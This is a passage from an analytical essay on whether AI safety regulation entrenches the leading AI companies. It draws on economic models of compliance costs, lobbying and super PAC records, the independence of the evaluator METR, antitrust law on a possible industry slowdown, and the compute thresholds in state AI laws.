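Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εs measures how strongly the small firms expand their output. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than Δp. Suppose it has half the market, ε is 0.5 and εs is 1. A rule that adds 10 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by 5, so the dominant firm gains if its average cost rises by less than 5. The price rises by the full 10 if customers have no alternative, and not at all if they will pay nothing extra.

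The formula covers costs that grow with output, such as checking every answer a model gives. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't make the next unit more expensive, so it helps the dominant firm only if it makes some rivals close or stay out of the market. The fixed-cost version of the accusation is therefore easier to test, because one can count the firms.

### Objections to the theory of capture

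Many economists accept that Stigler found something important but think he exaggerated it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now treat the article and the idea as almost the same thing. A ProMarket essay lists the article's weaknesses, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". The legal scholar Richard Epstein's piece in ProMarket's anniversary collection, *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), has the phrase "industry often comes second" in its title.

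Some industries did not ask for the rules that govern them. American carmakers fought for years against a federal requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the law later made airbags compulsory. Stigler conceded that heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards hurt those industries, though he regarded such cases as exceptional. Some firms may still benefit from a rule their industry resisted, but nobody can tell who wanted a rule just from knowing whom it regulates.

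AI companies don't form a united industry in Stigler's sense either, since Meta and Nvidia have opposed the slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI called for. The split looks more like a case that Hviid and Olczak cite from the economist Sharon Oster. In the 1970s, American makers of brand-name drugs lobbied for rules that would put makers of generic drugs at a disadvantage. Critics who allege something similar in AI need to say which companies would pay less than their rivals to comply with the rules.

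Politics can also favour small firms. When the United States shared out its oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought this was typical, because small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them. The same influence could win start-ups an exemption from AI rules.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, takes a less absolute view than Stigler. He thinks a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, an established company can prove that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than a small innovator can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 were harder on small banks than on large ones. On this view, showing that an AI rule burdens newcomers is not enough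 to reject it, because the rule might also prevent enough harm to be worth the loss of competition.

### Exemptions by size

The simplest way to avoid excluding small firms is to exempt them. Amodei cited such exemptions in August 2026, in a social media reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He rejected as a false choice the idea that regulation concentrates power and its absence disperses it. He called the Silicon Valley habit of equating regulation with capture, and capture with concentration, "overly simplified", and said the effect of a rule depends on what it requires. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He gave as examples California bills that exempt companies below a certain size, and a testing process that would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others.

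This is right as theory. In the example with five firms, a rule that imposes costs only on the existing firms helps a newcomer compete. But Amodei was defending his own company's proposals, and an exemption doesn't protect every rival. The firm most likely to threaten Anthropic is one about to train a frontier model, and it will lose the exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor. An exemption can also discourage growth. A company that earns 30 just below the limit and could earn 60 above it will stay small if crossing the limit costs 44.

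Amodei added that the kind of pacing Anthropic would prefer would hold back the best models without constraining companies that were catching up. If so, it would shrink the leaders' advantage. Karpf suspects that a leader gains most from a slowdown, but that would be true only if the rule also slowed the companies behind. A law called a pacing law could slow only the leaders or the companies behind them too, depending on its text.

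The limit also has to change as technology does. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a rule aimed at today's most advanced models will soon apply to ordinary ones. This is a particular problem for a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a model at the threshold that costs $100 million to train today will cost $25 million in four years, and many more firms will be able to train one. Ball would prefer to regulate frontier companies as a whole, because a company is a more stable target than any one model.

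### Costs that grow with the firm, and rules that create trust

A rule can also charge firms in proportion to what they sell. In the five-firm example, if the ordinary fixed cost is 80, each firm makes a net profit of 20. A charge of 3 per unit reduces each firm's output from 10 to 9.5 and its net profit to about 10. Each firm pays 28.50, and all five stay. If each had to pay 28.50 as a fixed sum instead, one would leave and the four survivors would make 35.50 each. Incumbents would therefore lose from the per-unit charge but gain from the fixed one, even though both charge each firm the same amount. In AI, a fee based on revenue would be closer to the per-unit charge, and a compulsory safety report closer to the fixed one.

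In both versions, regulation only adds costs. But if a rule makes customers trust the product, they may pay enough extra to cover the cost of complying. Suppose compliance raises the fixed cost from 100 to 144, but also raises the most customers will pay from 60 to 72 above unit cost. Gross profit per firm becomes 5184/(n + 1)², which is 144 with five firms, so all five can cover the fixed cost and stay. Salop and Scheffman also allowed for a strategy that raises demand as well as costs, in which case customers can be better off even at a higher price.

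Newcomers might gain the most from such trust. A hospital may buy an AI system from Microsoft on reputation alone, but it can't easily judge a start-up's system unless an independent auditor vouches for it. Harrison Rolfes argued that a reputation for caution protects the largest AI companies. A certificate that any firm could earn would weaken that protection, provided it was affordable and credible.

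*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a licence designed to be a barrier to entry for unsafe providers only. Every provider pays an entry fee, then earns an amount that depends on evidence about its model. The regulator designs the licence so that a provider whose model breaks the rules can't expect to recover the fee, and so has no reason to enter. The paper assumes that a provider enters whenever its expected earnings exceed the fee, so it doesn't account for a start-up that has a safe model but can't raise the money for the fee.

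### Liability as an alternative

Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg would rather rely on the courts to make companies pay for the harm they cause. This approach suits small firms because they pay most of the cost only if something goes wrong, although insurance and legal advice cost money from the start. But liability works worst for the catastrophes that Amodei and Altman warn about, because a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up worth $10 million faces the same maximum loss whether its model does $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger harm.

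*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system and decides both how much to disclose and how much to spend on preventing harm. Regulators can punish the company only if they find evidence, some of which it controls. Customers who can't easily switch to another supplier have little reason to monitor the system. Under these conditions, the company may disclose the required minimum and spend too little on preventing harm.

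In their numerical example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent if the company takes no precautions. It falls to 37 per cent when switching is difficult and independent auditors have no access, to 27 per cent when switching is easier, and to zero when independent auditors have access as well. Burnat and Davidson also find that liability tied to actual outcomes leads the company to take more care even when the evidence it controls is poor. Their model has only one seller, so it can't be used to measure entry, but it implies that critics of regulation should fear compulsory documents most, because these could impose a fixed cost on newcomers and still prevent little harm. Making it easier to switch suppliers would reduce harm and also help a newcomer win customers.

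Ball combines liability with regulation. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify AI developers, and the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Certification would be voluntary, but a large company with much to lose in court would probably pay for it, while a start-up that couldn't afford it would remain exposed to lawsuits and might still be at a disadvantage.

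### Models of AI safety rules

Most AI products pass through more than one company. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a regulator that can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The developer acts first, then the specialist builds on its work, and they share the revenue.

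To illustrate the simplest version of their game, suppose that every unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and that adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.5, because beyond that point additional safety costs it more than it earns.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
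|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe than no rule at all. The developer knows that the law will force the specialist to reach 0.8, so it adds no safety itself and leaves the specialist to pay for all of it. With a rule for each company, the developer can't do this, and both end up better off than without regulation. Each was willing to do more if it could rely on the other, and the law lets them rely on each other.

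This matters for entrenchment because the developer is usually the large company and the specialist the small one. In the second row, a rule that doesn't apply to the developer raises the developer's profit and eliminates most of the specialist's profit. Laufer and colleagues show that regulating the uses of AI instead of the models can help the largest companies at the expense of the firms that build on their models. People often propose this approach to spare innovators.

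Rules other than safety rules can divide profits in the same way. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, consider policies that increase competition over quality, such as stopping firms from exaggerating what their AI products can do. In their economic model, these policies always benefit consumers, but they raise the AI model provider's profit and lower the profits of the firms that adapt its models.

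Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about minimum standards. Again one company provides an AI model, but here several competing firms use it and bear the cost of accidents. The provider and the firms can both pay for safety training, which makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it can't charge the firms for the full benefit of a safer model.

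In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces the total invested in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms that use its AI model. Laufer and colleagues get a different result, which he attributes partly to their model's simpler costs and its lack of competition between specialists. A legislator can't tell from theory alone which model fits a particular market. In both models, however, a moderate rule can leave companies better off by getting a provider to make an investment that everyone wanted but nobody would pay for.

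Tsoy also finds that an overly strict standard cuts profits, slows the adoption of AI and may drive the provider out of the market. This is the fixed-cost argument again, but the model has only one provider, so it can't show whether a challenger would leave before the leader. It also assumes the regulator enforces the rules perfectly, and it leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the reason frontier developers give for wanting rules.

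*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a newcomer and an incumbent, and finds that pressure for safety can help the newcomer. Each company divides its training data between making its model perform well and making it safe. The incumbent has to meet a stricter safety standard because regulators and the public watch it more closely. The newcomer can enter once its model performs at least as well as the incumbent's.

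If an incumbent must give up some performance for safety, a newcomer with no safety constraint can match it with a limited amount of data, even when the incumbent's data are unlimited. Without the safety requirement, such an incumbent would normally be impossible to catch. The stricter the incumbent's standard, the less data the newcomer needs. If the incumbent's data are limited too, the newcomer gains this advantage only once the incumbent has a lot of data. Using a figure from research on language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues find a middle range in which the newcomer's requirement grows as the incumbent's data to the power of 0.75, so an incumbent that collects 16 times as much data forces the newcomer to collect only 8 times as much. Beyond that range, extra data hardly help the incumbent.

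This supports Amodei's point that stricter rules for leaders can make a market more open. But the model contains no fixed compliance costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that every customer picks the best-performing AI model, and they don't examine whether the newcomer survives after entering. A more awkward result is that the newcomer gets in by being less safe, which they warn leads to a race to the bottom on safety. That may be tolerable if small companies' models can't do much damage, but it would defeat the purpose of the rule if a newcomer could build something as dangerous as the leader's model.

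The newcomer's advantage also shrinks as the two safety standards get closer. When the incumbent has unlimited data and the newcomer faces a slightly weaker standard, halving the difference in performance that the two standards allow multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8. When the difference is already smaller, halving it multiplies the data needed by about 15. If the standards are identical, no amount of data is enough. A legislator who wants every powerful model to be equally safe therefore can't count on this effect to help new companies compete.

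## Lobbying records: what AI companies have asked governments for

If the largest AI companies want regulation to keep rivals out, their lobbying should include requests for rules that would burden rivals more than themselves. They have made a few such requests, but much more often they have asked for lighter rules or for a single federal law to replace state laws.

### Positions on particular laws

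The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021. In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. Google and Microsoft had argued that the burden should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Google also asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the law. The final Act exempts much of it. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it and Meta refused.

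The model by Laufer and colleagues suggests that a large developer can shift costs onto the small companies that adapt its AI models if it gets itself exempted from a rule, without asking for any new one. The usual account of regulatory capture overlooks that Google and Microsoft stood to gain in this way.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models, was the companies' best chance to get a demanding state law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source developers. Anthropic wanted a weaker bill. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's argument that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits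 probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was about a year old, had said California should probably pass the bill. Three established developers therefore opposed the bill while the owner of a newcomer supported it, which is the opposite of what the entrenchment claim predicts.

The companies were friendlier to the narrower laws that followed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies that met federal or European requirements as complying with California's, and Meta called the law a positive step after he signed it. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked Congress for a national law. But a company gives up nothing by welcoming a law that the governor has already signed. By then,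 a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already made the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first major target.

The companies disagree most sharply over preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own rules on a subject. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it in March 2025. That summer the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were pressing the Senate to approve a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei wrote against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The companies' positions have hardly changed since. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic supports the stronger laws of states such as New York and California.

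Preemption could affect competition in either direction. A start-up can't afford lawyers in 50 states, so one national law might help it more than it helps Google. But if Congress bans state laws without replacing them, every developer escapes regulation, including those with the most dangerous models.

| Company | Has backed | Has opposed or tried to weaken | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
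| OpenAI | A single federal framework; the White House accord | SB 1047; strict European duties for general-purpose models | One set of rules instead of many |
| Anthropic | SB 53 and the RAISE Act; tighter export controls on chips; the accord | The early version of SB 1047; the ban on state AI laws | A reputation for safety; weaker Chinese rivals |
| Google | Federal preemption; the accord | SB 1047; European duties for open-source software | Fewer duties for its models |
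| Meta | The accord | SB 1047; the European code of practice | Freedom to release open-weight models |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most capable models; the European code | European duties for developers; state AI laws | Fewer duties as a supplier of AI |
| Nvidia | The accord | Export controls on chips; separate state laws | Chip sales |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A single national standard | SB 1047; the RAISE Act | Its stakes in AI companies, including OpenAI |

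Of the companies' proposals, licensing best fits the charge of regulatory capture. Altman and Microsoft both proposed it in May 2023 for the most capable models. Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told the Senate that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Anthropic has moved the other way, saying in July 2026 that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

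Anthropic wants the United States to tighten export controls on advanced chips and to stop foreign companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The American Conservative points out that these measures would hold back Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. Export controls are meant to slow foreign rivals and cost Anthropic very little, so they fit Salop and Scheffman's idea of raising rivals' costs better than a safety audit does. But many people with no shares in Anthropic also want to keep the best chips from the Chinese government. Nvidia opposes the controls and would sell more chips without them, so neither company's position is much evidence of whether the policy is right.

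Ball argues against a central AI regulator, partly because special interests could influence it. But he writes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for regulation to protect themselves from competitors in recent decades. He expects at least as much pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching.

### Lobbying budgets and elections

Anthropic first registered to lobby in Washington in 2023. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its third-quarter spending that year at $50,000 or more, compared with Meta's $5.1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were records for all three, but ordinary sums for a large technology company. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic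 and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* notes that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

American disclosure forms list the subjects a company raised, but not what it wanted done about them. Anthropic listed children's online safety, export controls and a bill about who pays for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI listed copyright, AI safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Altman said in September that nobody needed to wait for an antitrust exemption. He could believe that and still want one, but his remark gave little sign that OpenAI was lobbying on the subject.

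Much more money has gone into elections. In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, favours a single national approach to regulation and has raised $125 million. The Los Angeles Times reports that $25 million of this came from Brockman and his wife and $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though its head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it.

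Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs, supports stricter rules and opposes preempting state AI laws without a strong federal standard. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic says neither donation may be used to influence an election, but if its money covers the group's education budget, the group can spend more of its other money on candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network.

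Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. One committee funded mainly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and he lost in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Meta planned to put $65 million into state elections through its own committees.

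Few of these advertisements discuss AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The election results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. The money may still influence legislators, who have seen what happened to Bores.

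Spending fell sharply after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The super PAC had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke the disclosure rules.

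Public First Action had a large budget to support AI regulation in the elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. A bigger network, with money from OpenAI's president and one of OpenAI's main investors, opposes the state laws that are supposed to protect companies like OpenAI from competitors. Anyone who thinks the whole industry wants regulation for its own protection has to explain that opposition.

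Anthropic's donations are harder to interpret because they fit both sincere concern and a wish for rules that suit the company. Their size is little evidence of sincerity, since $40 million is about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

### Research on industry influence

Lobbying records miss private conversations, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts from European or British organisations. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

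Wei and colleagues asked interviewees which channels of influence mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. One example is a company's voluntary safety policy becoming the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about training data, in 9. Donations came up in only 4 or 5, but the interviews took place well before Leading the Future existed.

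Most interviewees feared that companies would weaken or prevent regulation. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them played it down. One said developers weren't yet trying to build barriers to entry because their products weren't yet profitable. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The first reason no longer holds, since AI companies now have very large revenues to protect. The second still applies to firms that want to train a frontier model, but not to a small company that adapts an existing one.

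A former congressional staffer described a more plausible route to entrenchment, in which a large company may ask the government to write its existing practices into law, so that it pays nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. In the five-firm model, incumbents gain most in this case. The possibility deserves attention whenever a frontier developer offers its own safety policy as a model for legislation, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have.

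Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But most of the experts they interviewed did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. Newcomers lobby as well. Two of the experts mentioned Mistral, a French start-up that used a former government official to seek an exemption from the European AI Act.

Yew and Judge argue that safety work itself can be a way of resisting regulation. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. A company avoids a law when, for instance, it encrypts or disguises data so that privacy rules no longer cover it. It changes a future law when it persuades officials that its own tests and voluntary promises are enough. Companies call AI testing rigorous when they ask the public to rely on it but immature when a legislature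 wants to make it compulsory, and they can cite each new research grant in support of either claim.

This describes some of the lobbying over SB 1047 well. The argument doesn't require the safety work to be fake, and Yew and Judge say explicitly that the techniques may protect people too. But they rely on selected statements, so they can't show how often the tactic succeeds. Someone can sincerely believe that testing is useful but too immature for detailed law. The tactic would also weaken regulation for everybody. One of their examples, an exemption for open-source software, helps small developers as well as Google.

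*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles. The most common were the claim that regulation stifles innovation and attempts to get around existing law. Journalists write about conflict more than about quiet cooperation, so the count is a poor measure of how companies spend their time. Like the interviews, however, it points to too little regulation as the main danger.

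For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI policy proposals and requests for information from American agencies. Removing very short submissions, duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664, and they used a language model to extract the evidence each one cited. Businesses cited less than most other groups, although one theory of regulatory capture predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

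Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory. But they counted citations and did not record what each comment asked for or whether the agency agreed. Trade associations cited far more law than individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed argument to them. Companies that can get private meetings also have less need to include citations in public comments.

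### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They promised to govern themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would set up safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

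A voluntary accord can't keep a start-up out of the market, because it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. Meta and Nvidia, which had rejected the call for a slowdown, also signed, so it was hardly a plan by Anthropic and OpenAI against everyone else. The risk is that the minimum standards will describe what six rich companies already do, and that Congress or large customers will later demand the same of everyone. The accord would then have worked in the way the congressional staffer described. For now, the signatories have also avoided the binding rules that Amodei says are necessary.

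### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

The value of an outside audit depends on who does it. David Sacks has accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." His accusation is based partly on documented facts and partly on a guess about money.

METR began as a team in a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff include former employees of Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

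METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it evaluates. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Townhall points out that this fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

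Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader of its first large funding round, with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, among the other investors. So the charities of at least two early investors in Anthropic have supported METR, and Sacks's words are accurate but incomplete. The Townhall column incorrectly says that Moskovitz led the round. The columnist, Erick Erickson, acknowledges that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.

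A viral post by the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR through two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. Forbes did report that Moskovitz and his wife moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, but did not name it. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't mention Anthropic, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy has partly funded METR, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Even if Open Philanthropy did fund METR, nobody has shown that proceeds from Anthropic shares reached it.

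None of this shows that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. Since October, six METR employees have had offices, computers and internal access at the company, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. In their November findings, they disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. SE Gyges raises a more serious objection, that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away whatever power METR has.

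The clearest financial conflict involves a different evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying to evaluate it. The American Conservative puts the price at $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator must be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates. But an evaluator that depends on a client's fees has a reason to please that client, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate bonds. Anthropic concedes this and has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

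For now these ties threaten the quality of the audit more than they threaten competition, because neither METR nor Accenture can stop another company from selling a model. If a law made their approval compulsory, an evaluator that was lenient with Anthropic and strict with a start-up would be a barrier to entry. A legislature could reduce this danger by licensing several evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

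### The cartel charge

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Sacks called this an attempt to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition. The American Conservative argues that frontier developers would have a motive to form one, because they spend enormous sums on training for fear of being overtaken. If all of them slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its place.

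It is reasonable to suspect a cartel, although cartels usually fail when outsiders can expand. Meta has rejected the slowdown, and Chinese developers would gain ground on any American company that slowed down, so the leading companies would need a government to slow their rivals too.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering whether it had good effects, because scarcity lets sellers charge more. They judge less familiar agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court might treat slower progress in AI as restricted output, since customers would get a worse product for the same price. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. An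 agreement to slow AI progress would also restrain the development of a product, although it would delay a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule against price competition among engineers, who said that cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that a profession may not decide for itself that competition is unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing each other was dangerous would risk the same ruling.

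On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They claim the companies largely reached an agreement on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs trace it to the employees' July letter, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

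The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and the public record makes that difficult. The four executives endorsed different plans, and Google went on releasing models. The Sherman Act also allows companies to follow one another without an agreement. Internal messages about a common pace would make an agreement easier to prove.

The plaintiffs' exception for lobbying follows the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965. In the first, railways had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, much like the weight limits Stigler studied. The court ruled that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from petitioning the government together, even if they hope to damage a rival, because citizens must be free to tell the government what they want. In the second, it confirmed that this covers appeals to officials as well as legislators.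 American antitrust law therefore generally permits companies to seek what critics call regulatory capture.

The protection doesn't cover shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor. It doesn't cover private coercion either. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take cases until the city paid them more, even though the city had passed a law giving them the raise. AI companies likewise may not jointly stop work to force Congress to slow them all down, though they may jointly ask it to. In 1988 the court refused to protect a manufacturer of steel conduit that had packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. It could also refuse to protect AI companies that rigged a private body's auditing standards against open-weight models.

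In November the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts it had asked opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may warn each other about a dangerous fault but may not discuss prices or release dates. In 2015 Congress granted a narrow exemption that let companies share information about cyberattacks but still forbade them to fix prices or divide up markets. A compulsory limit on the pace of development would not need an exemption, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

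## Legal texts: which developers the laws and proposals cover

David Sacks's objection about fixed costs depends on which companies have to pay them. An audit requirement can't drive a start-up out of the market if it doesn't apply to the start-up. Each law's scope clauses define which companies must obey it.

Most of these clauses start with a compute threshold, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs during training. The usual figures are 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, one training run costs roughly $140,000 at 10²³, $14 million at 10²⁵ and $140 million at 10²⁶. A small start-up could afford a run at the lowest threshold, but only a company with very rich backers could afford one at the highest.

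The table covers three American state laws, the EU's rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task), a bill in Congress and Anthropic's proposal. In the American rows, "large" developers are those that meet the revenue or spending test.

| Text | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending test | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large: over $500 million revenue a year | All: basic facts about each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large only | January 2026 |
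| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | As California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also registration and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large only | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As California | As New York. Large: also a yearly outside audit | As New York | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
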